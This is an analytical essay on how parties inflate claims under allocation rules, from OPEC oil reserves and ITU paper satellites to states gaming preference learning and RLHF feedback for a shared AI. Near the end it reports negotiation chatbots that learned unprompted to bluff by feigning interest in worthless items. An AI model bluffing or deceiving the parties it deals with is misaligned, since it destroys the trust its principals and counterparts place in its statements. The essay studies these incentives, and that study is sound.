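The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) supports the price of oil by limiting how much its members produce. Each member gains if the others produce less, but wants a large quota for itself. The members first agreed on quotas in 1982, and several soon exceeded theirs. In 1986 they looked for a lasting formula for setting quotas. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* (2003), they listed eight criteria, including reserves, production capacity, past output, population and foreign debt.

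If OPEC quotas depended on reserves, a member could gain by declaring more oil in the ground. Members reported their own reserves, and many regarded the details as a state secret. The table's figures, in billions of barrels, come from *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (2005), an Oil & Gas Journal article by a former OPEC researcher.

| | Year of jump | Increase | Later figure | Years without change | Oil produced in those years |
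|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 26 | 96.5 | 1991–2002 | 7.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 64 | 98.1 | 1987–95 | 6.7 |
| Iran | 1986 | 34 | 92.9 | 1986–93 | 8.3 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 28 | 100 | 1987–95 | 4.3 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 85 | about 261 | 1991–97 | 20.9 |

The increases total 237 billion barrels. Subtracting them from the later figures gives earlier reserves of about 34 billion for the Emirates, 59 billion for Iran and 72 billion for Iraq. Sources disagree on some details. The American government data in Transport Geography's *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991* date Iraq's increase, from 47 billion to 100 billion, to 1988 and Saudi Arabia's to 1990.

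The unchanged figures are almost as suspicious as the jumps. Saudi Arabia pumped nearly 21 billion barrels in seven years and reported about as much oil left at the end as at the start. All five sets of figures could be right only if new finds and better estimates had offset production almost exactly every year.

Some of the increase was probably justified, however. Scientific American's *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998) explains that the governments had inherited their earlier estimates from private oil companies, which had probably counted only the oil they were very likely to recover. But it found no major discovery or new technology that could justify the whole increase, which it put at 287 billion barrels for six countries. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2008* also concluded that the 1986 and 1987 revisions were driven by quota negotiations and had little to do with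 discoveries or physical appraisal of known fields.

Another explanation is retaliation. In 1988 Venezuela doubled its reported reserves by including 20 billion barrels of heavy oil that it had known about for years. Oil & Gas Journal's *Better Understanding Urged For Rapidly Depleting Reserves* says that this raised Venezuela's quota, perhaps unintentionally, and that other members responded with huge increases. The dates fit this explanation poorly, since Kuwait, the Emirates and Iran had all raised their figures by 1986. The same article says nobody really knows whether Venezuela's new figure was too high or its old one too low.

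How far quotas followed reserves is also uncertain. Owen, Inderwildi and King (2010), in *The status of conventional world oil reserves*, write that OPEC agreed to set quotas in proportion to reserves. But according to a report from the time, MEES's *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988), the search for a "scientific" formula had failed because members disagreed about how much weight to give each factor. When OPEC overhauled its quotas in 1993, it reached a compromise based mainly on past output. The prospect of a formula therefore seems to have been enough for members to inflate their reserve figures, even though OPEC never adopted one.

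If the Emirates, Iran and Iraq had divided a joint quota in proportion to their declared reserves, the increases shown in the table would have raised the Emirates' share from 21% to 34%. Iraq's share would have fallen from 44% to 34%, even though it had added 28 billion barrels to its claim.

By 2003 OPEC members were reporting almost five times the reserves that other producers needed to sustain the same output, and the *Oil & Gas Journal* judged that manipulation had made the reserve figures useless for setting quotas. A country that had more oil than its neighbours could no longer prove it by reporting a higher figure.

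This seemed to happen again in 2010. Iraq, which then had no quota but could expect to need one as its output grew, raised its declared reserves from 115 billion to 143 billion barrels. Within days, Iran raised its own from 138 billion to 150 billion (Tippee, 2010, *OPEC's reserves reflect politics*). Tippee also calculated that even if politics accounted for 30% of Iraq's earlier figure, its oil would last 95 years at recent rates of production. A minister who exaggerated the reserves would therefore have left office long before a shortage could reveal it.

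### Letting outsiders measure capacity

In November 2025 OPEC+, a wider alliance that includes Russia, agreed to base its production targets for 2027 on outside assessments of each member's production capacity. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) reports that capacity means the average maximum output a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a full year, including planned maintenance. Countries can ask for a new assessment every year.

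A country's oil production capacity is easier to check than its reserves, because engineers can inspect wells and pipelines, and the country can demonstrate its capacity by pumping. In 2003, the *Oil & Gas Journal* proposed that each OPEC member do this by producing at full capacity for 30 days a year.

The plan had to allow for countries that American assessors couldn't inspect. An American consultancy would assess most members, and a non-American firm would assess Russia and Venezuela, which were under sanctions. For Iran, OPEC+ would use average output from August to October 2026, as estimated by outside observers. This method needs no cooperation from the government, but it measures a country's output rather than its capacity.

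War in the Middle East complicated the assessment in 2026 by disrupting projects that would have added capacity, and some members failed to supply information the assessors needed, according to Shafaq News' *OPEC+ delays 2027 oil capacity review*. Iraq then rejected its result. Its oil minister insisted the country could reach 5.2 million barrels a day, while Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks with Opec to raise oil quota* (2026) puts the consultants' preliminary figure at 4.9 million. The IEA separately estimated 4.87 million, according to Fakti's *Iraq disputes OPEC+ assessment of its oil capacity*.

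Iraq and outside observers also disagreed about how much oil Iraq was already producing. According to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review*, Iraq reported almost 4.9 million barrels a day for October, but OPEC's outside sources put output at 4.49 million. The war could explain an honest disagreement about capacity, but not why Iraq's figure for its past output was about 9% higher.

On 29 November 2026 the members endorsed the assessments as a reference for the 2027 baselines but gave dissatisfied countries until the end of March to continue talks with the consultants, according to Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026). The next day Iraq's deputy prime minister for energy said the country was in talks to raise its quota to 5.9 million barrels a day, which is 700,000 more than its oil minister had said it could produce.

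Outside measurement has therefore reduced the disagreement but not ended it. In the 1980s the United Arab Emirates nearly tripled its declared reserves, and nobody could prove the figure wrong. In 2026 Iraq's claim was about 6% above the consultants' independent estimate, and its partners could compare the two.

But the consultants who measure a country's wells can't measure its willingness to leave OPEC, so their assessments can't stop it from threatening to quit. Angola left in 2024 after receiving a lower target than it had asked for. The Emirates left in 2026 and then raised their output to record levels. Iraq also threatened to quit if its assessment was too low, though it later withdrew the threat.

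When shares depend on a measured figure, countries also have a reason to change what the assessors measure. The Saudi energy minister praised the new process for rewarding those who invest in production. A member could respond by building capacity that it doesn't expect to use, just to earn a larger quota, though this would cost money, unlike declaring another 50 billion barrels of reserves. Some members raised similar problems in 1986, complaining that counting capacity favoured countries rich enough to keep some idle, and that counting past output encouraged overproduction.

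### Satellites that exist only on paper

Countries that want to operate satellites file their plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that registers orbits and radio frequencies. Operators of later systems must coordinate with those already on file to avoid interference. An early filing therefore gives a country a claim on scarce orbits and frequencies, although no formula turns the size of the filing into a share. If filing is cheap, a country has reason to file for satellites it may never launch, known as paper satellites.

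By the mid-1990s there were so many speculative satellite filings that Lyall (1996) warned in *Paralysis by Phantom* that they could halt the whole procedure. In 1997 the ITU's members began requiring countries to name the manufacturer and launch company and to give delivery and launch dates, but the queue kept growing. Satellite Today's *Paper Satellites* (2000) counted 1,352 cases waiting in December 1999, almost twice as many as in January 1998, and a delay of 90 weeks. The magazine concluded in 2004 that the disclosure rule had done little to reduce the backlog. Countries with speculative plans could apparently supply the details nearly as easily as those with real ones.

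ITU's *Plenipotentiary Conference 1998* (1998) reports that the members also considered a refundable deposit but could not agree on it. Supporters argued that a deposit could be large enough to discourage paper satellites without deterring real projects. An ordinary fee of $1 million would cost every country the same, whatever its chance of launching. If the $1 million were instead a deposit, returned once the satellite was in orbit, a country with a 90% chance of launching would expect to lose $100,000, while one with a 5% chance would expect to lose $950,000.

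The members accepted a fee to cover the cost of processing each filing. They insisted that the fee was not meant to fight paper satellites, because they regarded filing as a sovereign right. Even so, coordination requests to the ITU dropped markedly in 2002, and the delay in handling them fell from 154 weeks to 129, according to Satellite Today (2003).

The fee may not have caused all of the improvement. Some countries had rushed to file before it took effect, which would have reduced the number of requests afterwards even if nobody had given up a project. The ITU had also become more efficient. But countries withdrew many filings they had already made, which suggests that they hadn't valued them much.

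Many countries also didn't pay. By December 2004, 17 national administrations owed money on 139 invoices from the previous two years, and Satellite Today's *ITU Wrestles With Filing Fees* (2005) expected that most would never pay. The ITU cancelled the filings, which removed some that had probably never been serious but left its budget short. It later clarified that cancelling a filing does not cancel the invoice. Unpaid bills remain a problem. Examples in ITU's *Cost recovery invoices for satellite networks filings* (2025) range from 570 to 57,920 Swiss francs. Even the largest is tiny compared with the cost of building and launching a satellite, so the fee is more likely to deter careless filings than a determined attempt to reserve an orbit.

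Deadlines address that problem more directly. A country loses its priority if it doesn't bring a system into use in time, and in 2019 the ITU's members added milestones for large constellations in low orbits. An operator must launch set fractions of its constellation by set dates, or its rights shrink towards what it has launched. Exaggerating therefore brings no lasting gain, but an exaggerated claim can still hold up other countries until the deadline, which may be years away. These rules matter more now that countries have filed for constellations of hundreds of thousands of satellites.

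### Emission permits in Europe

The European Union's emissions trading system began in 2005. Factories and power stations had to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and they could trade allowances. In the first phase, which ran through 2007, each government drew up a plan stating how many allowances it would give its own industries, and the European Commission reviewed the plans.

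A government that overestimated its industries' needs could give those industries valuable allowances at little cost to itself. At €20 each, for example, 10 million extra allowances would be worth €200 million to the firms that received them but would increase the total supply by only about 0.5%. The resulting drop in price would affect every country in the market.

The first verified emissions data came out in May 2006. According to NS Energy, 21 countries had allocated an average of 1,829.5 million allowances a year and set aside another 73.4 million for new plants and auctions. Their verified emissions for 2005 were about 1,785.3 million tonnes, which left a surplus of 44 million allowances, or 2.4% of those allocated. *Over-Allocation or Abatement* (Ellerman and Buchner 2006), which used later data, found that emissions were about 4% below allocations. The 2008 version, which also covers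 2006, found a gap of about 3%.

A surplus doesn't prove that governments exaggerated. Allowances had a significant price in both years, which gave firms a reason to cut emissions, so some of the surplus may reflect cuts prompted by that price. Ellerman and Buchner wrote their paper to separate the two explanations. Forecasts can also be unintentionally wrong by a few percent, especially when governments have no verified figures to start from. Still, the Commission itself attributed the generous first phase to heavy political lobbying, according to EWEA's *emissions trading scheme flawed allocation process exposed* (2007), a wind industry report. The Commission said in its defence that it had needed to make concessions to get the system running.

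A surplus of 3% or 4% is small compared with the jumps in declared oil reserves. The Commission could object to a plan, whereas nobody audited OPEC's reserves. Governments also knew that verified emissions would expose a wildly inflated forecast within about a year.

Even with verified figures, governments proposed only small cuts. Rogge, Schleich and Betz (2006) examined 18 national plans for the second phase, from 2008 to 2012, and found that the proposed totals were on average about 3% below actual emissions in 2005. From 2013 the EU set a single cap for the whole system, so governments no longer chose their own totals.

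Basing future allocations on verified emissions can also backfire. If a country expects its emissions this year to determine its allowances for the next phase, it has less reason to cut them. OPEC members had the same objection to counting past output. One way to avoid this problem is to use data from a period that ended before anyone knew the rule.

### Paying for a larger share of Intelsat

Intelsat was founded in 1964 to build and own a global system of communications satellites. Under the agreements that took effect in 1973, each member's investment share followed its measured use of the satellites. Votes on the governing board were weighted by investment share, but a larger share also required a member to supply proportionally more capital.

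Suppose three states run a shared AI on these terms, at a cost of $100 billion a year. A uses 50% of the computing power, B 30% and C 20%, so they pay $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion and hold votes in the same proportions. C can increase its influence only by using more computing power, not by announcing that it needs more. To hold 30% of the votes, it would have to pay about $10 billion more each year. If it exaggerated its needs during planning, its share would fall to match its actual use once metering began.

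C would still run pointless calculations to gain votes if it valued 10 percentage points of influence at more than $10 billion, and it might when the decision is about who controls a powerful AI. The rule therefore limits exaggeration in the same way as the payments discussed earlier and gives richer states the same advantage.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes basing a joint project to build AGI on Intelsat. Earlier writers had usually used the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as the model. Forethought argues that Intelsat is a closer match because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, and because Intelsat showed that several countries could build a strategically important technology together.

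A later Forethought proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, is more specific. A small group of democratic countries would found the project, with votes tied to their equity, and the United States would hold 52%. The proposal would also ban training the most advanced systems outside the project.

The 52% share gives the United States a majority whatever the other members invest. The United States may not join without it, since a country that leads in AI has a good alternative to joining. But the most important share would then be negotiated rather than measured, and the United States would have a reason to overstate how well it could do alone. Intelsat's rule also let members' shares change as their use changed, but in an AGI project, one early decision could matter more than decades of later adjustments.

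### What states could measure in a bargain over AI

Several of the quantities that states would discuss in a bargain over AI resemble oil wells and satellite traffic, in that a state could gain without reporting them falsely.

| Quantity | How others could check it | What a state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Inspections, chip sales, electricity use | Hide chips, or buy more than it needs |
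| Investment in a joint project | Audited payments | Outspend poorer partners |
| Use of a shared AI | Meters on the system | Run unnecessary work |
| Planned data centres | Deadlines for building them | Hold up others until the deadline |

Checking computing power would require access that governments may be reluctant to give, as some OPEC+ members were. If a government refused inspections, its partners could use the method applied to Iran as a partial substitute, estimating capacity from electricity use and known chip purchases. To encourage cooperation, they could agree in advance to use a low estimate when greater capacity would justify a larger share for that government, and a high estimate when enforcing a limit on capacity.

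Deposits and deadlines would suit claims about the future. A state that asked for 30% of a shared supply of chips because it planned to build large data centres could pay a deposit, and lose both the deposit and the unused chips if it hadn't built the data centres within two years. The ITU's experience suggests that the deposit should be collected before the chips are allocated, because sovereign states may ignore an invoice sent afterwards.

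None of these methods can measure moral stakes or credences in values. A government's spending on AI safety partly reflects its priorities, but also depends on how rich the country is and what its leaders hope to gain by seeming concerned.

States could try to replace stakes with something measurable, such as population or the damage that an accident would do to their economies. OPEC tried this with need, using a list of criteria that included population, dependence on oil exports and foreign debt. Its members objected that counting population might give populous countries quotas larger than they could fill, that counting dependence on oil would give everyone similar quotas, and that counting debt would reward bad financial management. Population statistics can't settle how much weight population deserves, so a government that could no longer inflate its figures could still insist, sincerely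 or not, that fairness required whichever measure favoured it.

Measured quantities are also weak evidence of who has the most to lose. A poor country with no data centres might suffer as much from a serious accident as the countries that built the system. If votes were allocated by computing power or investment, it would have almost no vote on how much risk those countries could take.

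## AI systems that infer what each state wants

A government's conduct may give some indication of how much it values an outcome, which cannot be measured directly. A government that warns of accidents while cutting its safety budget gives its partners reason to doubt the warning. An AI system serving several states could infer each state's values from such evidence instead of asking. This would help only if states found it harder to mislead through their actions than through their statements.

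### Learning from demonstrations

In an assistance game, an AI acts for a person whose goals it doesn't know, and learns them by watching what the person does. The AI is built to serve those goals, so the person has no reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends the model to several people who want different things. Each person demonstrates how they would act, and the AI infers a reward function for each of them, which assigns a number to how much that person values each situation. The AI then acts to maximise the sum of these rewards, or some other combination of them. Because the AI serves the whole group, one member can gain by demonstrating preferences they don't have.

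A demonstration gives the demonstrator some direct reward and also influences what the AI does later. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if the direct reward matters little enough, Gibbard's theorems on voting also apply to demonstrations, so only dictatorships, lotteries and two-outcome rules can prevent strategic misrepresentation.

One common method pools all the demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would make the AI's behaviour match their average. A demonstrator can exploit this by aiming for:

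misleading demonstration = (number of demonstrators × own ideal) − (sum of the others' demonstrations)

For example, if a state's ideal is 60% and its partner is at 10%, the state should aim for 110%. Since the limit is 100%, it should go to 100%, just as A claimed certainty when the parliament averaged credences.

Fickinger and colleagues tested such a method in a simulated grid of 30 squares with three features. One person liked the first two features about equally and didn't care about the third. An honest demonstration worked best when this person's partner cared only about the first feature, but a misleading one brought a higher total reward when the partner cared only about the third. The best demonstration therefore depends on what the partner wants, so a state with good intelligence would again have an advantage.

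### Making false conduct expensive

In a second paper with the main title *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can quickly find the most misleading demonstration, so the difficulty of finding one offers no protection. They proposed relying on the demonstration's consequences instead. They call a mechanism "collegial" if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions that they would lose more by pretending than they would gain.

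Suppose each party and the AI take one action, and each party values every action at a whole number up to *M*. Let *β* be the weight a party puts on the results of its own action relative to those of the AI's action. A party that demonstrates an action other than its favourite loses at least *β* and can gain at most *M* through the AI. If *β* is greater than *M*, no party gains by lying, whatever method the AI uses. If values needn't be whole numbers, this guarantee requires *β* to exceed *M*/*γ*, where *γ* is the smallest gap between any party's best action and its next best.

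In the three-state example, the highest value is 10 and the smallest gap is C's 3, so *β* must be above 3.3. Each state would have to care more than three times as much about its own conduct as about the shared AI's choice.

Particular methods can need less. Suppose each state adopts a rule for AI at home, and the shared AI copies the most common one, drawing at random if all three differ. Honest states adopt Permissive, Strict and Middle, and A's expected payoff from the draw is 5.33. If A adopted Middle instead, the shared AI would too. A would gain 0.67 from the shared rule but lose 4 from having Middle at home, if the two rules matter equally. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, for plurality voting with three voters and three options, giving the demonstration (here, the home rule) as much weight as the shared outcome cuts the share of preferences that can make lying worthwhile from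 a third to a ninth.

However, honesty isn't clearly better here, because A's false conduct would have led the AI to the compromise, which all three states prefer to the draw.

Even honest demonstrations show only what each party likes best. An AI that watched the three states would see three different favourites and could not tell that Middle has the highest total value. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting each party choose several times and rewarding only choices it hasn't made before, which reveals its whole ranking. Half the time, their mechanism picks an option at random, regardless of the rankings. Otherwise it gives each option one point for every first place, a half for every second and a third for every third, then draws an option with probability proportional to its points. In the three-state example, this selects Middle only 35% of the time. The expected total value is 16.5,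 compared with 22 for Middle and 16.3 for a purely random choice.

### What a government's conduct reveals

For a state, the equivalent of a demonstration would be a budget, a law or a gain it chose to forgo. Each can require a government to give something up, whether or not a shared AI is monitoring it. As with costly signals, the conduct's value as evidence depends on how much a government that didn't mean it would have to give up.

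Suppose a state doesn't fear AI accidents but wants a strict shared rule because it would burden its rivals. The rule is worth $6 billion to the state. To appear worried about accidents, it could ban a risky use of AI at home, which would cost it $1 billion a year. If the AI system judges states by two years of conduct, the state spends $2 billion on the ban and gains $4 billion overall. The system would have to observe more than six years of conduct to make the pretence unprofitable, and the state could repeal its ban once the shared rule was in place.

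The collegial condition is therefore easiest to meet where a shared AI decides little. A country's laws on medical records affect its people every day, so the country is unlikely to distort those laws to influence a joint health service. But if the AI will act for decades, *M* has to cover everything a state could gain over that period. If lying could win a state control of most future resources, no safety budget is large enough to remove the incentive to lie.

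Fickinger and colleagues use the chatbot Tay to illustrate the problem of learning from conduct that has few consequences for the people engaging in it. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations, and in less than a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The paper argues that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have hurt the people who made them.

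An AI could avoid being misled by some staged conduct if it studied only what governments did before they knew the AI would be used. That record would soon be out of date, and the government that produced it may have since lost power. The record would also be ambiguous, since a state with a small safety budget may be poor or optimistic about the risks rather than indifferent to them.

Observing more of the same behavior won't always reveal what a state wants. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that watching a party respond to one fixed policy can leave an observer unable to choose well against that party, even with unlimited observations. Suppose state A has always developed AI as fast as it can, and state B has done the same. If A slowed down, B might slow down too, or it might use the chance to pull ahead. B would have behaved the same way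 so far in either case, so A can find out which is true only by trying some restraint.

Bergerault and colleagues give a method for choosing such tests, and the loss from remaining errors shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tests. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) finds that an observer who can pay the parties and send them signals can learn what they want. But Bergerault and colleagues assume that the observed party gives its best response each time, apart from some random error. A government that knew it was being tested could show restraint until the tests ended.

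### Training a model on strategic feedback

States could also shape a shared AI by judging its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers fit a scoring model to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. If governments appointed the people making the comparisons, each comparison would in effect be a vote on how the model should answer.

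Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with enough data and a flexible enough scoring model, the standard method of learning from human feedback ranks answers as the Borda count would, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. States could therefore gain by ranking a strong rival to their preferred answer last, as A did in the earlier Borda example. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people giving feedback become strategic once they understand the rule.

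States could also manipulate the list of answers. Suppose two states rank Permissive first, Middle second and Strict third, while a third state, B, ranks Middle first, Strict second and Permissive third. Permissive and Middle tie with 4 points each. If B gets a slightly worse copy of the Strict answer added to the list, Middle wins by 7 to 6. Adding a slightly worse copy of the Permissive answer instead would make Permissive win by 7 to 5. Language models often produce near-copies, so whoever chose the answers to compare would have a lot of hidden influence.

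*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a lie that works even when the system learns each party's values perfectly. In a version with two states, A cares only about speed and B only about safety. One policy provides half a unit of each, and another provides three quarters of a unit of speed and no safety. Honest feedback leads to the first policy, which is worth 0.5 to each state. If A answers as though it disliked safety, the system adopts the second, which is worth 0.75 to A and nothing to B.

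A single dishonest party can do far more damage than this. In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, one party pretends to care about a feature that nobody values but that accompanies its favourite policy. The system then adopts that policy, although it is almost worthless to the group. Among states, B might claim to care deeply about a technical standard that only its own companies meet.

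### What honest feedback costs

Making the training strategyproof can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt Gibbard's theorems to prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case, where *k* is the number of parties (so at most a tenth with ten states).

They propose a method that does better under stronger assumptions. It estimates how much each party values each feature of the AI's behaviour and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that fit the data. If it could recover each party's reported values exactly, nobody could gain by lying. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, which shrinks tenfold when each party gives a hundred times as many comparisons, as long as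 the comparisons cover the possible policies well.

The method assumes that the AI can adjust every feature independently, so that more safety never means less speed. That assumption excludes most of what states negotiate about. The welfare guarantee also doesn't apply to three governments with opposed interests. It relies on many parties with values drawn from the same population, because only then is the median likely to be close to the average.

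*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies a remedy described earlier, a separate two-way vote on each question, to the questions an AI will face. Random dictatorship is one such rule, and a single model can reproduce its average results by varying its answers. The table shows how much random dictatorship loses on people's actual choices, as a share of the best possible improvement over tossing a coin. A higher majority margin means more agreement.

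| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Which answer a language model should give | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

These losses are moderate, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove such losses can be almost total when a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose. The four sets of choices didn't have that pattern, but a negotiation over AI easily could if one state believed its survival was at stake and the rest had only a slight commercial interest.

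They also show that, under idealised conditions, standard training has the same average effect as letting a randomly chosen person answer each question, which gives nobody a reason to lie. This seems to conflict with the findings on manipulation, probably because the results depend on how the model uses its scores. If the model gives each answer about as often as people prefer it, the process works like proportional chances voting. If developers train the model harder to give the top-scoring answer, the process works more like an ordinary election, and people can again gain by lying.

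Payments can preserve more of the welfare. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports how many members it has and how much it values possible answers. The developer maximises the total reported value, minus a penalty for changing the original model too much. Without payments, a group that sees some value in every answer can always gain by understating the value of the one it likes least. A version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment makes honest reporting each group's best strategy.

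Sun and colleagues tested this with Llama-2 7B, a small language model. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it differed from the other group. With the payments, honesty was the best strategy in every case they tested.

The exact payments would be expensive to calculate, because the developer would have to train the model again without each group to see how much worse off that group's report left the others. If training cost $1 billion, a project with ten states would spend another $10 billion to find out what each owed. Using saved versions from the main training run avoids the expense but loses the guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, though the developer may owe money to some of the groups. The payments also require an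 objective that adds up the groups' values, which rules out the product in the Nash bargaining solution.

A developer can encourage honesty without payments when answers can be checked against facts. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give more weight to people whose past feedback proved accurate, which makes honesty the best strategy in their model. Their examples include traffic reports that road sensors later confirm. Like the earlier schemes that reward accuracy with influence, this could work for states' forecasts of chip production but not for their credences in values.

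### AI negotiators and confidential checks

A government might instead tell its true values to an AI that negotiated on its behalf. By the same logic as the revelation principle, each government would be honest with its own AI, because the AI could then work out which bluff would serve that government best. The AIs would still lie to each other.

The states could agree to use only AI negotiators that pass on their instructions truthfully, and inspect the software to make sure. Each government would then have a reason to lie in its instructions. For example, A could overstate its fallback to its own negotiator and gain as much under the Nash solution as by lying to B directly.

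Some evidence suggests that AI negotiators learn to bluff without instruction. In 2017 Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained chatbots to divide books, hats and balls worth different amounts to each side. Some of the chatbots feigned interest in an item worthless to them, then gave it up as if making a concession. State A did much the same when it overstated the importance of inspections in the vote-trading example. This experiment is weak evidence of how well an AI would bluff against an experienced foreign ministry, but it suggests that developers who wanted an honest negotiator would have to train bluffing out of it.

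AI may be more useful for checking records that a state won't show its partners. The states could jointly inspect a checking system, run it on a sealed computer and let it release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a country has more than 100,000 advanced chips. A zero-knowledge proof, a related cryptographic tool, can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

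Inferring what each state wants could be valuable in bargaining. In the earlier dispute over computing capacity, the talks failed three times in ten because A couldn't tell whether B was resolute. If A could learn this from a trusted system, it would offer 40 units to a resolute B and 20 otherwise. The talks would never fail, A's average would rise from 68 to 74, and neither kind of B would do worse. A mediator with such a system would also no longer need to let good deals collapse to discourage lying.

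A checking system would work best for things states could already measure if not for secrecy, such as chip stocks, training runs and safety test results. Even then, it can check only the records it receives. A government could leave out a secret data centre or forge its records, so partners would still need outside evidence such as electricity use. Repeated questions would also reveal more than each one seems to, since seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any whole number from 1 to 128.

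A state's resolve is harder to check than its chips. Cabinet minutes might be the best evidence of resolve, but once ministers knew that a foreign-approved AI system would read the minutes, they would choose their words with that in mind or stop writing things down.

### States without fixed values

All these methods assume there is a true value to find. This is doubtful even for individuals. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people's answers in such training often don't express a real preference. Removing the most inconsistent people from the data changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

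A government can have inconsistent preferences even if each person in it has consistent ones. Suppose three ministries have equal influence. The economics ministry prefers Permissive, then Middle, then Strict. The foreign ministry prefers Middle, then Strict, then Permissive, and the defence ministry prefers Strict, then Permissive, then Middle. Two of the three prefer Permissive to Middle, two prefer Middle to Strict, and two prefer Strict to Permissive. The government has no favourite, so what it says it wants will depend on which options it compares last.

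An AI trained on comparisons from all three ministries would score the options equally, because their Borda counts are equal. It would infer that the state was indifferent, even if every ministry cared a great deal about the choice.

A government may decide how much it values something only when a partner asks what it would accept in exchange. Until then it has no settled value to misreport, and its opening demand may be a sincere attempt to find one. Elections can later change that value. A shared AI could let states revise their values when a new government takes office, but any government that wanted better terms would then have a reason to claim that its values had changed when only its tactics had.
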